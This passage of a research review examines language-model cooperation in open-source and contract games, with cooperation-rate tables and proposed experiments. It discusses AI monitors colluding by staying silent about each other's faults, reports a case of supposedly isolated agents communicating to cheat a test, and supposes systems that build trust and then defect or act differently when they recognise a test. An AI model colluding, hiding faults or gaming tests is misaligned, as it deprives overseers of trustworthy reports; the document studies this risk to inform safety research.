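Machine-checked proofs could favour honest programmers, because a reader who demands a proof of cooperation, as FairBot does, doesn't have to detect every trick in the code. Current models can do a lot of the work of producing machine-checked proofs. Over roughly two months, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of a formalisation of about 159,000 lines for Duclaux and colleagues, who designed its definitions, statements and structure.

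That work covered small programs in a purpose-built language with ten basic constructions. Ordinary software is much harder to verify. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not attempt to verify their models' Python programs, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet such a standard. A proof is also useful only if it covers the right statement, since a program could provably cooperate with one opponent and still defect against a slightly different one.

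### Ability and the tendency to cooperate

A model that recognises a cooperative opponent may still choose to defect. Affonso's April 2026 study is useful here because it compares models from seven companies and, for some of them, several generations. The models played 38 games, usually for ten rounds, and knew the number of rounds in advance. They saw the full history of play but no code, and could not sign contracts.

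The models were similar on measures of coordination and strategic reasoning but differed widely in how often they cooperated.

| Company | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
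| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Two Haiku models | 39–40% |
| Anthropic | Four larger models | 69–72% |

Affonso emphasises that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's models and rose among Google's. But the OpenAI figures compare small models, and GPT-5.4, which is larger and newer, cooperates almost as often as GPT-4o Mini did. So the data don't support a general rule that more capable models cooperate either less or more.

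The rates also depend on the opponents. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per condition. The other 16 models also played each other and themselves, with five trials. Most of the cooperative models respond to what their opponent does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. A player with those rates that begins by cooperating would cooperate in about 94% of rounds against an unconditional cooperator and 14% against an unconditional defector. Some of the gap between Anthropic's smaller and larger models could therefore come from differences in their opponents.

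Affonso's final-round results are particularly relevant to open-source games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round. If Claude did the same in an open-source game, a researcher might conclude that readable code had caused cooperation that would have happened anyway.

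Newer models are largely untested in these settings. Sajja and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate agreements and carry them out, but nothing enforced the agreements. Duclaux and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, among other models, as research tools but not as players. No published experiment appears to have let models of that generation read their opponents' code or make binding contracts in a social dilemma. Cooperation rates changed so much between the generations Affonso tested that results from older models are a weak basis for predicting how newer ones would behave.

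### Points in a game and goals outside it

Most of the experiments told at least some of the models to earn as many points as they could. Tewolde and colleagues did this to find arrangements that produce cooperation even among purely selfish agents, because cooperative prompts and training work only if users and developers choose to use them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that generosity can be the wrong behaviour for an agent that acts for someone else. An agent with access to a person's savings, for example, should not give money away without permission.

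The instruction probably affects the results a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that defected almost every time under this instruction in Tewolde and colleagues' unmodified games, but it was also one of the four Anthropic models that cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's study, which did not test such instructions at scale. Affonso's games also differed in having several rounds, so the instruction may explain only part of the gap.

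Tewolde and colleagues found that models gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for most of their decisions. This fits the theory that contracts and mediators work by changing incentives. But a model that follows an instruction to maximise points in one game may behave differently from a system with lasting goals of its own. Such a system might cooperate in many small interactions to gain trust and then defect in an important one. It might also accept a contract's penalty to gain something that wasn't considered when the penalty was set.

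Stated payoffs also make bargaining easier. In most of the experiments, each player knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other. Hammond and colleagues explain that parties without this knowledge face a trade-off, because a more ambitious demand would bring them more if the other side accepted, but is more likely to be refused. Negotiations can then fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. Hammond and colleagues warn that general advances in AI may not solve this problem by default, since it comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

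Contracts can also fail when a player's true payoffs are hidden. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a 2-point penalty is enough to deter defection. But if one player secretly gained 3 points by defecting, it could sign the contract, defect and still come out ahead after the penalty. Access to that player's code would help only if it revealed how much the player stood to gain or whether it would defect anyway.

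### From pairs to larger groups

The experiments with readable strategies all used two players. Some of the others had three to five, but the hardest problems may appear only in larger groups.

Contracts that everyone must sign are more likely to fail in larger groups. If each player signs with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, two players reach an agreement 90% of the time, ten players 60% of the time and fifty players 8% of the time. Players that read each other's programs are also more likely to misjudge at least one of them in a larger group. Suppose a reader cooperates only if it judges every other program in its group to be cooperative, and each judgment is 88% accurate. In a group of ten such readers, it would correctly recognise all nine others 32% of the time. A more lenient rule would produce more cooperation but would also let some defectors benefit from it.

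More capable models might raise these percentages, but groups also make coalitions possible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner propose testing whether two agents would team up to beat a third. Being able to read each other's code would make this easier, because each agent could submit a program that cooperates only with its partner. Cooperation between some members of a larger group can leave the other players worse off, unlike mutual cooperation in a two-player dilemma.

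### Avoiding conflict or enabling collusion

Cooperative AI studies how AI systems with different goals can reach results that benefit all of them, and researchers in the field have good reason to welcome these experiments. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a situation in which parties whose interests partly overlap end up with a result that could have been better for some without being worse for others. This definition includes both wars and the overuse of shared resources. Credible commitments and mutual transparency could prevent some of these failures. Tewolde and colleagues hope their benchmark will help people who design markets and protocols for AI agents.

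Duclaux and colleagues see a danger in the same abilities. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to check or challenge another. In debate, for example, two models argue against each other in front of a judge. Suppose two AI systems review each other's work. Each gains by reporting the other's faults, but both would be better off if neither reported anything. They are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means staying silent, which harms the people who rely on the reviews. Two FairBots would stay silent. Duclaux and colleagues therefore argue that designers should control how much such systems can learn about each other.

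Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and warn that it could undermine safety methods that depend on systems not cooperating. Keeping agents' code private would not be enough to rule it out, because agents can collude without reading each other's code. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and collaborated on cheating in a test, some of them at the risk of failing their own tasks.

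The optimistic and pessimistic readings are compatible. Both expect transparency to help agents cooperate, but they differ on whether that cooperation harms anyone else. Most of the experiments counted only the players' own points, so the same payoffs could describe two countries that avoid an arms race or two companies that fix prices. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem", in a taxonomy described in *Institutional AI*.

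One option is to allow transparency in some settings and restrict it in others. Agents that trade for different people could read each other's programs, while a monitor's code could stay hidden from the system it checks. Hiding the code would not remove every basis for cooperation, because the two may be copies of the same model, and most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated after being told only that the other agent reasoned in a similar way.

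### Experiments that could separate the two readings

A direct test would add a third party to an open-source game. The researchers would vary whether the players can read each other's code and, separately, whether their cooperation harms the third party. The prompt would state the harm plainly, and the players' payoffs would stay the same in every condition.

| When readable code increases cooperation | Most likely explanation |
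|---|---|
| Only when it harms nobody else | Models use transparency to avoid conflict but are less willing to collude |
| Whether or not it harms somebody else | Transparency makes both kinds of cooperation easier |
| In neither case | Retaliation or a general tendency to cooperate explains the earlier results |

Such a test would need more games than most of the existing experiments ran. Researchers would need nearly 400 independent games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in cooperation from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments cost little, which suggests that an experiment of this size would be affordable.

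Gemini 3 Pro would suit a ten-round game because it never cooperated in the final round of Affonso's games. If it cooperated in the last round with readable code but not with hidden code, retaliation could not explain the difference, since no round would follow. Claude Opus 4.6 already cooperated in more than half of final rounds, so researchers would have to look for an increase from that rate.

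To test whether greater ability helps models more with deceiving or with detecting deception, researchers could ask several generations of models to write programs that look cooperative but defect. Each generation would then judge all of these programs, mixed with honest ones. If newer writers fooled newer readers more often than older writers fooled older readers, cooperation based on reading code would become less reliable as models improved. In a second condition, researchers could ask the writers for machine-checked proofs to see how much verification helps.

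Another variation would test how much enforcement matters by having the model publish a program but leaving it free to choose a different move. A large fall in cooperation would mean that results from ordinary open-source games apply only where someone can guarantee that the published program runs.

None of these games would directly test AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Hammond and colleagues call for research into whether AI systems can collude in safety-critical situations and which safety methods are most vulnerable. An experiment could plant faults in a system's work and count how many a monitor reports. Researchers could tell the monitor nothing about the system, name the model it runs on, or show the system's full instructions. They would first have to check that the monitor can find the same faults when it has no reason to stay silent, since otherwise a lack of skill could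 look like collusion. They would also need a realistic setting, because a monitor that recognised the test might report faults it would ignore elsewhere. If Duclaux and colleagues' theory applies to language models, monitors given more information about the system should report fewer faults when both systems benefit from silence.
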